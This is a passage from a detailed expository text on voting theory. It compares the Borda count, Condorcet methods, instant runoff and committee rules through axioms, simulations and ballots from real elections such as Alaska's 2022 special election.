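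This comparison applies a different test to each method. Pairwise majority fails only if the profile itself contains a cycle, while the Borda count fails if any of the redrawn profiles reverses a pair. If pairwise majority also failed whenever redrawing the ballots could create a cycle, it too would fail in nearly every election. For example, even if 98 of 100 voters preferred A to B, the ballots could be redrawn as 49 ABC, 49 CAB and two BCA. A then beats B by 98 to 2, B beats C by 51 to 49, and C beats A by 51 to 49.

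Ranking all the candidates also affects unanimity, which requires the social ranking to put x above y if every voter does. If three voters all vote ABC, plurality and minimax both correctly elect A but violate unanimity by tying B and C. Plurality ties them because neither has any first places, and minimax because the worst defeat of each is 3 to 0. With three voters and five candidates under IAC, the violation rate is 40.9 percent for plurality, 20.3 percent for Nanson's rule and 18.9 percent for minimax. The Borda count never violates unanimity. With ten or more voters, all of these rates are below 1 percent because voters hardly ever all agree about a pair.

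Dougherty and Heckelman (2020) used a different test for IIA in an earlier study of three-candidate elections. Their IIA failure rates for Copeland's rule under IAC are about 20 percentage points lower than Pandit and Cutrone's, which are close to 100 percent with 30 or more voters.

### Scoring rules on 400 elections per axiom

Hornischer and Terzopoulou count a violation of IIA only if a loser comes to win. For each axiom, they drew 400 profiles to which it applied, with 1 to 55 voters and 1 to 5 candidates, and measured how often each rule satisfied the axiom. Besides the Condorcet requirement and IIA, they tested the Pareto principle, anonymity and neutrality.

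These are the satisfaction rates under IC, in percent:

| Rule | Elects the Condorcet winner | IIA | Average of all five axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Voting | 100 | 43.0 | 88.6 |
| Strict Nanson | 100 | 40.0 | 88.0 |
| Baldwin | 100 | 39.2 | 87.9 |
| Kemeny | 100 | 39.2 | 87.9 |
| Learned rule | 96.8 | 41.2 | 87.6 |
| Black | 100 | 35.2 | 87.1 |
| Borda count | 95.5 | 37.2 | 86.5 |
| Top cycle | 100 | 29.0 | 85.8 |
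| Copeland | 100 | 28.0 | 85.6 |
| Plurality | 80.2 | 28.5 | 81.8 |
| Anti-plurality | 74.2 | 24.8 | 79.8 |

The Borda count does clearly better than Copeland's rule on IIA and somewhat worse than Stable Voting. The three rank in the same order under the Mallows, urn and spatial models, where the Borda count scores between 32.8 and 37.2 percent. Its score for electing Condorcet winners is between 92.8 and 95.5 percent across all four models.

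Nanson's rule shows how much the definition matters. It is in the worst group in Pandit and Cutrone's simulations, with a violation rate of 100 percent, but a close variant is second best among the standard rules here. Pandit and Cutrone penalise the rule for tying candidates it eliminates in the same round, even if every voter prefers one of them to the other. Hornischer and Terzopoulou look only at who wins. (The variant is strict Nanson, which they call weak Nanson.)

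Small elections raise all the scores. About two fifths of the sampled elections have only one or two candidates, and in those the Borda count always elects the Condorcet winner. This helps explain why its score of 95.5 percent is so far above the exact figure of 85.4 percent for five candidates. IIA doesn't apply with one candidate and can't fail with two. By a rough calculation, two-candidate elections make up almost a quarter of the sample for IIA. Without them, the scores would be lower and further apart but in the same order, with Stable Voting at about 25 percent, the Borda count at about 17 and Copeland at about 5.

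With 400 profiles, a score near 40 percent has a margin of error of almost five points. When Hornischer and Terzopoulou repeated the check five times, Stable Voting averaged 40.5 percent on IIA, strict Nanson 38.3, the Borda count 37.7, Black's rule 36.0 and Copeland's 28.5. The middle three are too close to rank confidently.

The comparison leaves out approval voting because it includes only rules that take rankings as input. If each voter's approvals stayed fixed, approval voting would satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in every election.

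### A rule learned from the axioms

Hornischer and Terzopoulou also trained neural networks to choose winners without showing them the results of any existing rule. They penalised a network for passing over a Condorcet winner, for electing a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival, and for electing nobody. Their most successful network turns each ballot into a list of numbers and averages these lists over all voters, which makes the rule anonymous. They made it neutral by averaging its results over every renaming of the candidates.

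The learned rule does better than the Borda count on both axioms in the table. Averaged over five checks, it reached 45.9 percent on IIA, more than any of the five known rules in that comparison, although Hornischer and Terzopoulou hadn't trained it on that axiom. Its overall average in that comparison was slightly above Stable Voting's under IC and the spatial model, but below it under the Mallows and urn models. Under IC, its set of winners differed from the Borda count's in 10.5 percent of elections and from that of Black's rule, the most similar known rule, in 9 percent.

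With further training, the network elected the Condorcet winner in all 400 sampled elections, but its score on IIA fell from 46.0 to 38.5 percent and eventually to 31.8 percent. Stable Voting does well on both measures, so a rule does not have to give up one for the other. In practice, no one can state the learned rule in a sentence or check a result by hand. There is also no proof that it always elects a Condorcet winner, whereas there is one for Stable Voting.

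### What averages and perfect scores hide

The overall averages make the rules look better and more alike than they are. Every standard rule in the table scores 100 percent on anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle, so these three axioms alone add 60 points to each rule's average. If we average only the other two axioms, Stable Voting scores 71.5 percent, the Borda count 66.4, Copeland's rule 64.0 and anti-plurality 49.5.

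Leaving out axioms that every rule satisfies doesn't change the order in the table, but adding others could. The Borda count's scores for the five axioms add up to 10.3 points less than Stable Voting's. The table omits reinforcement, which the Borda count always satisfies. Including it would put the Borda count ahead if Stable Voting violated it in more than 10.3 percent of the elections. That seems quite possible, because an electorate can split in so many ways and a single bad split would count as a violation. Participation, which is also omitted and also favours the Borda count, could have a similar effect.

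A score of 100 percent on a sample also doesn't prove that a rule always satisfies an axiom. If a rule fails in one election in 200, a sample of 400 still has a 13 percent chance of containing no failure. Proofs show that the rules with perfect scores on the Condorcet requirement always satisfy it. But two rules with perfect scores on the Pareto principle, the top cycle and anti-plurality, can violate it, as earlier examples showed.

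Anti-plurality's perfect score is hard to attribute to chance, because the sample should include elections with one voter, and anti-plurality violates the Pareto principle in every such election with three or more candidates. The score may come from how the researchers implemented the check. Either way, it is a good reason to compare simulated results with known proofs and counterexamples.

### How large is a violation?

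A violation rate counts every violation equally, whether one voter too many opposes the candidate or almost everyone does. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the size of violations. Its axiom is the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981 to protect minorities as well as majorities. Roughly, a group may block a candidate if its share of the voters and the share of candidates that all its members prefer to that one add up to more than 100 percent. For example, a group with 30 percent of the voters may block a candidate if its members all prefer more than 70 percent of the candidates to that one. The size of the violation is the largest amount by which any group's total exceeds 100 percent.

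In the five-voter profile this works out as follows:

- **A:** The two BCA voters are 40 percent of the electorate, and both prefer two thirds of the candidates to A. The sum is about 1.067, so electing A is a violation of size 0.067.
- **B:** The three ABC voters are 60 percent of the electorate, and they prefer one third of the candidates to B. The sum is about 0.933, so they can't block B, and the violation is 0.
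- **C:** All the voters prefer B to C. The sum is about 1.333, so the violation is 0.333.

By this measure, electing the Condorcet winner A is a small violation and electing the Borda winner B is none.

Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules with simulated voters and political opinions instead of candidates for office. For each of six topics, such as abortion and healthcare, a language model wrote 100 statements from the point of view of 100 invented people and then ranked the statements for each person. Each voting rule chose one statement based on only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The researchers ran 40 trials per topic and measured the violation against all 100 people and 100 statements.

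| Rule | Mean violation over six topics | Mean violation for the worst topic |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.0026 | 0.0075 |
| Schulze | 0.0047 | 0.0108 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0128 | 0.0233 |
| A statement chosen at random | 0.0180 | 0.0609 |
| Plurality | 0.0337 | 0.0865 |

The Borda count had the smallest mean violation of the four voting rules on every topic, and plurality was worse than choosing at random. But the gap between the Borda count and Schulze's rule averaged only 0.0021, which corresponds to about a fifth of one statement out of 100. A simple count of violations could make a gap this small look important.

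Like the Borda count, the measure gives results that depend on who else is running, which is one of Borda's most disputed features. If C withdraws from the five-voter election, the two BCA voters can no longer block A, so A's violation falls to 0. The three voters who prefer A are 60 percent of the electorate and prefer half of the candidates to B, so B's violation rises to 0.1. A defender of Condorcet methods could fairly object that the test has a built-in assumption that favours Borda.

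Chooi and colleagues think the number of similar options should matter when a group is looking for common ground. They imagine a language model that produces 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, Schulze's rule elects it because the rule treats the 99 clones as a single statement. Under the proportional veto core, the minority can block the insult, since its members prefer the other 99 percent of the statements. This argument is reasonable if the options are a representative sample of what people might say, but weaker in an election where parties choose how many candidates to nominate, because a party could strengthen its supporters' veto by adding clones.

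## How often do the axioms fail on ballots from real elections?

Many voters in real elections rank only some of the candidates, a problem that random models usually avoid. In *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) examined 430 sets of ballots from single-seat elections and found that 41.8 percent of voters ranked only one candidate, while 26.4 percent filled in the whole ballot. Some cities also limit how many candidates a voter can rank. Minneapolis allows up to three, however many are running.

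Condorcet methods handle short ballots fairly easily. A ballot that names only A counts as a vote for A against every rival and doesn't count in the contests among those rivals. The Borda count has to give the unranked candidates some number of points, and the choice of number can change the winner.

### Scoring a short ballot

Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, compare three ways of doing this. They give last place 1 point instead of 0, so a complete ballot for three candidates gives 3, 2 and 1 points. A ballot that ranks only A then counts as follows:

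| Version | Points for A | Points for B and C each | A's lead over each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Modified | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Averaged | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The untreated count gives ranked candidates their usual points and unranked candidates nothing. In the modified count, a ballot that ranks k candidates gives k points to the first, k − 1 to the second and so on, and nothing to unranked candidates. The averaged count, which Michael Dummett proposed, gives ranked candidates their usual points and divides the remaining points equally among the unranked ones.

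Each version of the count gives voters a different incentive. Under the untreated count, a voter who ranks A first and B second puts A ahead of B by one point, but leaving B off raises that lead to three. If enough voters ranked only their favourite, the result would be the same as under plurality. Under the modified count, leaving a rival off never increases a favourite's lead over that rival. But voters then have a reason to rank candidates they know nothing about, since only a full ballot can put a strong rival far below their favourite.

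*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) uses different names for similar rules. Its optimistic model scores unranked candidates in a three-candidate race as if they were second, and its pessimistic model scores them as last. The optimistic model is equivalent to the modified count, because the two differ only by a constant added to every candidate's points on a ballot. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (Lieberman and Jones, 2026) finds that with k-Borda, optimistic scoring encourages burying and pessimistic scoring encourages short ballots.

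The averaged count keeps more of the Borda count's guarantees. It treats unranked candidates as tied, so the identity between Borda scores and margins still holds, and a Condorcet loser still can't win. Fox and Bruyns prove this by replacing each short ballot with two complete ones that list the missing candidates in opposite orders. The other two versions can elect a Condorcet loser. Suppose two voters rank only A, two vote BCA and one votes CBA. The untreated count elects A with 9 points, against 8 for B and 7 for C, although three of the five voters rank A last.

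Baldwin's rule is attractive because it guarantees that a Condorcet winner is elected, but short ballots can break that guarantee. In the 2007 election for president of the American Psychological Association, James Bray beat all four rivals head to head, the closest by 51 percent to 49. Calia and colleagues calculate that Baldwin's rule would have elected someone else. They gave unranked candidates no points, and on that scale one rival had 39,518 points to Bray's 39,424. Across their 521 single-winner elections, Baldwin's rule elected the Condorcet winner 93.2 percent of the time when there was one, compared with 94.8 percent for the Borda count itself. Averaged scoring would restore the guarantee, because a Condorcet winner would again score above average in every round.

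### Steeper point scales

Fox and Bruyns also test two scales that give more weight to the top of the ballot. From last place to first, the exponential scale gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points, and the quadratic scale gives 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11. Both use averaging for short ballots. With three candidates the scales are identical, and the points for second place are a third of the way from those for last place to those for first. At this value, A and B tie in the five-voter profile (three ballots ABC, two BCA).

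These scales are mainly meant to protect candidates whom a majority ranks first. With ten candidates and complete ballots, a candidate can lose under the Borda count even if almost 90 percent of voters rank them first. The corresponding worst-case limits are 83 percent for the quadratic scale and 67 percent for the exponential one. However, both scales can elect a Condorcet loser, as can every scoring rule except Borda's.

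### Failure rates in 421 American elections

Fox and Bruyns applied all five versions to the ballots from 421 American elections between 2004 and 2023, from school board races to presidential primaries. The second column gives the number of elections each rate is based on.

| Failure | Elections counted | Exponential | Quadratic | Averaged | Untreated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner loses | 419 | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
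| A majority's first choice loses | 228 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Removing losers changes the winner | 396 | 4.8% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Truncation | 421 | 12.1% | 17.8% | 22.3% | 46.6% | never |
| Compromise | 421 | 17.6% | 16.6% | 13.8% | 10.0% | 20.4% |

All but two of the elections had a Condorcet winner, and 228 had a candidate whom a majority ranked first. The spoiler test covers only elections with ten or fewer candidates, because it involves removing every possible group of losers in turn.

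The averaged Borda count failed to elect 13 of the 419 Condorcet winners (3.1 percent), and the version with an exponential scale failed to elect 11 (2.6 percent), so changing the scale made little difference. The treatment of short ballots mattered more, since the modified count failed to elect 23 (5.5 percent). All these rates are below those for very large random electorates, which are 8.9 percent with three candidates and 14.6 percent with five.

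A Condorcet method would have had no failures in the first two rows, and could have had spoilers only in the two elections without a Condorcet winner. Most of the Borda count's spoilers occur in elections where it also fails to elect the Condorcet winner, so the first and third rows largely reflect the same problem.

The spoiler rate also depends on how a spoiler is defined. Calia and colleagues removed only one loser at a time and found spoilers in 8 of 444 elections (1.8 percent) under the Borda count, 29 under plurality, 5 under instant runoff and none under Baldwin's rule.

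The last two rows of the table cover tactical voting. A truncation failure means voters who prefer some loser to the winner could make that loser win by ranking fewer candidates. A compromise failure means they could make the loser win by moving it to the top of their ballots, above someone they like better. The untreated count is open to truncation in nearly half the elections, which is a strong reason not to use it. The averaged count does much better, because the points a voter withholds from one rival go partly to others.

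These rates measure opportunities, some of which would be very hard to use. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council race, the averaged count elects Yusra Arab, 949 points ahead of Cam Gordon. Gordon could have won if 950 voters from a particular group of 1,589 had moved him to first place. The voters in that group had different favourites, and many had ranked Gordon third.

*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) found lower rates for instant runoff in a different set of elections. Instant runoff passed over the Condorcet winner in 1.1 percent of them, had spoilers in 1.6 percent and allowed a compromise in 3.8 percent. But in 1.6 percent, extra support could have made the winner lose, which can't happen under any of the five Borda versions.

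The untreated count also elected a few majority losers, all in two-candidate races. In a 2018 council election in San Leandro, California, Aguilar had 11,902 first places and Thomas had 11,358. But more of Aguilar's supporters than Thomas's ranked both candidates, and each of those Aguilar ballots gave Thomas a point for last place, so Thomas wins by 30,286 points to 30,226. If last place earned 0 points, the untreated count would always follow the majority in two-candidate races.

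Fox and Bruyns report that the untreated count elected a Condorcet loser in 1.8 percent of 420 elections, but this figure can't be right. They say all these failures happened in two-candidate races, where the defeated opponent must be a majority's first choice. A majority's first choice lost under the untreated count in only three of the 420 elections, so the rate can't exceed 0.7 percent.

### Two elections in Alaska

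In August 2022, Alaska held a special election for its seat in the US House of Representatives. The Democrat Mary Peltola ran against two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. These are the ballots without write-in votes:

| First choice | No second choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 23,650 | 47,470 | 4,699 | – | 75,819 |
| Palin | 21,177 | 34,155 | – | 3,678 | 59,010 |
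| Begich | 11,181 | – | 27,165 | 15,488 | 53,834 |

Instant runoff eliminated Begich, who had the fewest first-place votes, and Peltola then beat Palin 91,307 to 86,175. But Begich was the Condorcet winner. He beat Peltola head to head 87,989 to 79,497 and Palin 101,304 to 63,709.

All five Borda versions elect Begich. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places, and half a point for each unranked candidate on a ballot that ranks only one, Begich gets 211,706.5 points, Peltola 186,983 and Palin 167,299.5. Begich wins because of his 81,625 second places, so he does worse on scales that give second place less relative to first. If first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, he wins only if second place is worth more than about 0.32. The exponential and quadratic scales make second place worth one third, which nearly eliminates his lead over Peltola.

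That small lead makes the steeper scales easy to manipulate. Peltola would have won if 5,478 of her supporters had left Begich off their ballots, or if 1,370 voters who ranked Palin first and Peltola second had moved Peltola up. Neither tactic works under the averaged count, even if every eligible voter uses it.

Fox and Bruyns conclude that the averaged count avoids every failure in this election, but they didn't test burying. Peltola would have won the averaged count by half a point if the 3,678 voters who ranked Palin first and Peltola second had put Peltola first, and 21,046 of Peltola's supporters had moved Begich from second place to last. All these voters preferred Peltola to Begich, so the averaged count was vulnerable to strategic voting in this election.

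The 2022 election for Alaska House District 6 shows the opposite problem. Sarah Vance, a Republican, ran against two independents, Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant.

| First choice | No second choice | Bryant second | Flora second | Vance second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance | 3,907 | 318 | 735 | – | 4,960 |
| Flora | 1,708 | 2,118 | – | 382 | 4,208 |
| Bryant | 125 | – | 185 | 41 | 351 |

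Vance had 52 percent of the first places and won under instant runoff, but the averaged Borda count elects Flora, by 11,352 points to 11,259.5. Vance would win the Borda count if Bryant, who had fewer than 4 percent of the first places, were removed, so Bryant affects the result much as C does in the five-voter profile. Vance beats Flora head to head by 608 votes, but Flora's margin over Bryant is 4,274 and Vance's is only 2,873.

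The modified count elects Flora by a larger lead of 1,192 points, while the untreated count elects Vance. The winners differ because about 79 percent of Vance's supporters ranked nobody else, compared with 41 percent of Flora's. The modified count gives such ballots little weight, whereas the untreated count gives them a great deal.

Flora's victory is hard to defend as a measure of strength of support. Nobody knows how the 3,907 voters who named only Vance felt about Flora and Bryant. The averaged count treats them as indifferent between the two, which gives Flora 1,953.5 points in an election decided by 92.5. Vance would have won if just 186 of the 735 voters who ranked Flora second to Vance had left Flora off their ballots.

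### Real ballots that no fixed scale can fix

Both Alaskan Condorcet winners would have won if second place had been worth between 0.33 and 0.47 points. The most efficient value for three candidates in the earlier calculations, about 0.372, lies in this range. Making second place worth slightly less than Borda's 0.5 points might therefore solve the problem in practice.

In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president in New York City, Donovan Richards was the Condorcet winner, beating Elizabeth Crowley head to head by 92,222 votes to 91,153. All five versions of the Borda count elect Crowley, because the two had almost the same number of first places and she had more second places. Under averaged scoring, Richards wins only if second place is worth less than 0.09 points, while Begich wins in Alaska only if it is worth more than 0.32. No single value elects the Condorcet winner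 in both elections, as we would expect from Condorcet's 81-voter example.

A 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, had no Condorcet winner. Hutchinson beat Resnick by 256 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 599, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 48. The margins fall in the same order as in the cycle of five ABC, four BCA and two CAB ballots. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule elect Hutchinson, whose only defeat was the narrowest of the three. Instant runoff and the modified Borda count also elect Hutchinson. The averaged Borda count elects Resnick, who had the largest victory.

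### Why a larger study prefers other rules

In 2024–25, the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy analysed about 4,000 ranked elections, including about 2,000 political elections in the United States, Australia and Scotland. Its researchers compared several versions of the Borda count with plurality, instant runoff, Condorcet methods and others, and also used tens of millions of simulated elections. They concluded that instant runoff and Condorcet methods perform best and nearly always agree with each other on real ballots.

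The institute's published summary gives this verdict without a failure rate for the Borda count, so the figures from Fox and Bruyns and from Calia and colleagues are a better guide to the size of the gap. The institute's criteria help explain the verdict. Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* sets them out, and several favour particular rules by definition:

- The spoiler test counts any loser whose removal changes the winner, which favours Condorcet methods because real elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) finds one in all but two of 538 American elections and in 98.7 percent of 1,070 Scottish ones.
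- The clone test adds a copy of a candidate and varies how often voters rank the copy above the original, from never to half the time. If they never do, the copy can't affect plurality or instant runoff, but this is the arrangement that helps a candidate most under the Borda count.
- A winner counts as "fringe" if their average Borda score is too far below the highest one. The winner of the averaged Borda count can never be fringe by this definition.
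- Another test counts winners who weren't among the top two in first places, which favours plurality and, to a lesser degree, instant runoff.

The researchers also tested monotonicity and whether voters could gain by staying at home. The Borda versions never fail either test, but the summary leaves this out and emphasises spoilers, strategic voting and weak winners. A reader who cares more about participation or reinforcement could accept all of the institute's data and still prefer the Borda count.

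The choice between instant runoff and Condorcet methods is less settled. According to IVN's *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting* (2025), the institute's report describes Condorcet methods as the most resistant to spoilers, but the institute leans towards instant runoff for practical reasons. Institute researchers Volić, Schultz and McCune write that cases like the Alaska special election occur less than 1 percent of the time.

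Mathematica's *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* reaches a different conclusion about instant runoff, ranking it and plurality at the bottom on every measure it uses. It also finds a consistent gap between Condorcet methods and all other rules. Both studies find that Condorcet methods do better than the Borda count.

Even this agreement depends on the criterion. In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), McCune, Jones and colleagues, including all three of the institute's researchers just named, simulated electorates from a large American survey that asks people how liberal or conservative they are. They measured how close each winner was to the median voter. If every voter knows where the candidates stand and ranks them all, the Condorcet winner is the candidate the median voter likes best. But when the simulation included ballots that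 ranked only some of the candidates and other realistic behaviour, the Borda count sometimes elected candidates closer to the median than Condorcet methods did, even though over 99 percent of the simulated elections had a Condorcet winner.

### The Borda Compromise and approval elections

An older argument for the Borda count, called the Borda Compromise, holds that anyone who must choose among five popular rules that aren't Condorcet-consistent should choose Borda. The other four are plurality, anti-plurality and the two rules that use plurality or anti-plurality scores to eliminate one candidate before a final vote. Some of the evidence for it came from surveys in the United States and Germany in which people scored politicians one by one.

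Political ballots support only part of this argument. In Calia and colleagues' 521 elections, the Borda count elected the Condorcet winner 94.8 percent of the time when there was one, compared with 91.3 percent for plurality and 98.4 percent for instant runoff. With three candidates, instant runoff is one of the rules the Compromise rejects. The difference probably arises because the survey data contain a score for every politician, while many real ballots contain a single name. Calia and colleagues gave unranked candidates no points, which puts the Borda count at a disadvantage. In Fox and Bruyns's data, averaging reduces the number of Condorcet winners the Borda count fails to elect from 20 to 13. A similar reduction in Calia and colleagues' elections would still leave it behind instant runoff.

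Approval voting is missing from all these comparisons because ranked ballots don't show whom a voter would approve. For three-candidate elections, McCune and Wilson use Bucklin voting as a stand-in. If nobody has a majority of first places, Bucklin voting adds each candidate's second places to their first places. This count resembles approval voting if everyone approves two candidates, but real voters could approve only one.

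Researchers who start from approval ballots face the reverse problem, because they must reconstruct voters' rankings before they can find the Borda and Condorcet winners. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* examines this problem with evidence from seven elections. Suppose three voters approve A and B, and two approve only B. If the first three prefer A to B, A beats B by 3 votes to 2. If they prefer B to A, B wins by 5 to 0.

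One way to fill this gap is to assume that the number of candidates a voter approves is unrelated to how that voter ranks them. In the example, everyone who approves a single candidate chooses B, so this assumption implies that the other three voters also rank B first. If the real rankings are those of the five-voter profile, the reconstruction is wrong about all three, and it would wrongly suggest that B, the approval winner, is also the Condorcet winner. The assumption fails whenever one candidate's supporters tend to approve more candidates than another's, as they might if their favourite is ahead in the polls. Approval ballots are therefore weaker evidence about Condorcet winners than ranked ballots, even when the count is exact.

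### Would voters fill in the same ballots?

Nearly all the political ballots in these studies come from instant-runoff elections or, in Scotland, from elections under a related rule that fills several seats. Ranking a second choice can hurt a voter's favourite under the Borda count but not under instant runoff, so with Borda, voters might leave more places blank or bury strong rivals, and parties might run more candidates. Fox and Bruyns argue that strategic voting would hardly affect how often Condorcet winners or majority favourites lose. This seems too optimistic, because they found tactics that could change the winner in a tenth to almost half of the elections, depending on the tactic and the version of the Borda count.

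Ballots cast under the Borda count itself would be better evidence. Kiribati uses it to nominate presidential candidates, and Slovenia uses it to elect two members of parliament for its Italian and Hungarian minorities. Nauru uses a steeper scale of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Calia and colleagues instead studied 77 sets of ballots for American baseball awards, where sportswriters vote under similar point scales. All the methods they compared agreed in 72 of the 77. Calia and colleagues think one reason is that the writers' votes are public, which puts pressure on anyone who departs from the consensus.

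One of the exceptions was the 2016 award for the best pitcher in the American League. Justin Verlander received six more first-place votes than Rick Porcello, but Porcello won the award and also beat Verlander head to head by 16 votes to 14. Two of the 30 voters left Verlander off their five-name ballots. Calia and colleagues suspect that some voters were burying a rival but found no evidence for it. The ballots alone don't show whether a vote was tactical or reflected a low opinion of Verlander.

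### Easy elections

Failure rates are also low because many elections have an obvious winner. Calia and colleagues' data include the 2020 Democratic presidential primary in Hawaii, which Joe Biden won easily after his last rival had withdrawn, and any reasonable rule would have elected him. Fox and Bruyns's 421 elections include two-candidate races, in which every version except the untreated count elects the majority's choice.

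Plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count, Baldwin's rule and the Condorcet comparison all picked the same winner in 85.4 percent of Calia and colleagues' 521 elections. The choice of rule could matter in the remaining 76 or so. The Borda count passed over a Condorcet winner in about 27 elections, which is about 5 percent of the full set and roughly a third of those where the rules disagreed. The 5 percent rate is more relevant to a city that wants to know how often it will face a disputed result, and the higher rate is more relevant to candidates in a close race.

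Failures are also more common outside politics. The 521 elections include 69 from trade unions and similar organisations, most of them with fewer voters. In these, the Borda count failed to elect 7 of the 66 Condorcet winners (10.6 percent), compared with 4.4 percent in the political elections. Cycles and tied contests also seem to matter more in small groups. *BallotRank* examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service and found a Condorcet winner in only 73.6 percent of them. Polls with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots.

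## Does the Borda count still do well when a committee is elected?

Councils, boards and shortlists have several places to fill, and a rule that picks a good single winner may still pick a poor group. The simplest committee version of the Borda count is k-Borda, which elects the k candidates with the highest Borda scores. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2015), in *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules*, compare it with nine other rules for ranked ballots, including Bloc and single transferable vote. Proportional approval voting and the method of equal shares use approval ballots instead. With n voters and k seats, these four rules work as follows:

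- Bloc gives a candidate one point for every ballot that ranks them in the top k, and elects the k candidates with the most points.
- Single transferable vote (STV) elects anyone whose votes reach a quota of just over n/(k + 1), and passes the surplus on to those voters' next choices. If nobody reaches the quota, it eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and passes those on instead. With one seat, this is instant runoff.
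- Proportional approval voting gives a committee 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/r points from each voter who approves r of its members, and elects the committee with the most points. A voter's second approved member therefore adds less than another voter's first.
- The method of equal shares gives each voter a budget of k/n and charges 1 for a seat. In each round it looks for candidates whose supporters can still afford a seat together, and elects the one who costs the individual supporter least. A second rule fills any seats left over.

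### What should a committee satisfy?

*The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (Aziz, Elkind and colleagues, 2017) compares two natural extensions of Condorcet's principle to committees. A Condorcet committee is one in which every member beats every non-member one to one. There is at most one such committee of each size, and sometimes there is none. A committee is locally stable if no sufficiently large group of voters all prefer the same non-member to every member. With n voters and k seats, Aziz and colleagues set the size of that group at just over n/(k + 1), while others use n/k. When there is one seat, the lower threshold is a bare majority, so a locally stable winner is a candidate who loses to nobody one to one.

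Even with two seats, choosing the Condorcet committee can conflict with local stability. Suppose three voters cast the ballot ABC and four cast CBA. B and C both beat A, so they form the Condorcet committee, and k-Borda elects them with 7 and 8 points to A's 6. But three voters prefer A to both members, which is enough to violate local stability at the lower threshold. The committee of A and C is locally stable, but it isn't the Condorcet committee because four voters prefer B to A.

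Three other axioms are also important here:

- Strong unanimity: if every voter puts the same k candidates on top, in whatever order, those candidates win.
- Solid coalitions: if at least n/k voters rank a candidate first, that candidate wins a seat.
- Justified representation: if at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of these voters approves a member of the committee.

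k-Borda satisfies strong unanimity. With m candidates, each ballot gives the k favourites at least m − k points apiece and everyone else at most m − k − 1.

Sometimes no committee is locally stable. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, 20 voters fill five seats, so by the n/k standard a committee is unstable if four voters all prefer the same unelected candidate to every member. Four voters rank A first and B second, and four rank B first and A second. The other twelve form two groups of six, each with its own three favourite candidates. Within each group, two voters rank these favourites XYZ, two rank them YZX and two rank them ZXY. If only X wins a seat, the four YZX and ZXY voters all prefer Z to every member. The same problem arises if only Y or only Z wins, so each trio of candidates needs at least two seats. That leaves at most one seat for A and B, and the four voters who rank the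 excluded candidate first prefer that candidate to every member.

### How a large minority can end up with nothing

Suppose ten voters fill three seats. Six cast the ballot ABCXYZ and four cast the reverse, ZYXCBA. For the two approval rules, assume everyone approves their top three.

| Rule | Count | Elected |
|---|---|---|
| k-Borda | A 30, B 28, C 26, X 24, Y 22, Z 20 | A, B, C |
| Bloc | A, B, C 6 each; X, Y, Z 4 each | A, B, C |
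| STV | Quota 3; A 6, Z 4; B gets A's surplus of 3 | A, B, Z |
| Proportional approval | 13 points for a 2–1 split, 11 for ABC | Two of A, B, C and one of X, Y, Z |
| Equal shares | Each side can afford one seat | One from each side; a second rule fills the third seat |

k-Borda violates all three representation axioms here. The minority has four of the ten voters, which is more than n/k (3⅓), yet Z has four first places but no seat, the four voters approve none of the winners, and all four prefer Z to every committee member. But A, B and C each beat X, Y and Z by six votes to four, so they are the Condorcet committee. Any rule that always elects the Condorcet committee would leave this minority out too.

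The same thing can happen to almost half of a large electorate. In another example from Aziz and colleagues, 1,000 voters choose ten of 20 candidates. If 501 voters rank the candidates in order from candidate 1 first to candidate 20 last, and the other 499 rank them in reverse, candidate i has a Borda score of 9,521 − 2i. k-Borda therefore elects candidates 1 to 10, and the 499 voters get none of their ten favourites.

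k-Borda does not always shut a minority out, however. If the four voters in the smaller example rank the majority's candidates in the order ABC instead of CBA, C drops to 18 points and X takes the third seat with 24. The minority is no larger than before. It gets a member because it now agrees with the majority about who the majority's weakest candidate is, which seems a poor reason to give a group a seat. X is also the minority's third choice, so k-Borda still violates solid coalitions by leaving out Z.

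A compromise candidate can also displace a voter's favourite. Elkind and colleagues give an example with two seats and two voters, who cast the ballots BCDA and ACDB. The seats could go to the two favourites, A and B, but C has 4 points to their 3 each, so k-Borda elects C and only one of them. This may be fine for a shortlist, where both voters would like to interview C, but it is harder to defend if each ballot represents half of a town.

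### What k-Borda guarantees instead

| Axiom | k-Borda | Bloc | STV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elects a Condorcet committee | no | no | no |
| Strong unanimity | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed majority | no | yes | no |
| Solid coalitions | no | no | yes, with at least k(k + 1) voters |
| Committee monotonicity | yes | no | no |
| Moving a member up never costs them their seat | yes | yes | no |
| Reinforcement | yes | yes | no |

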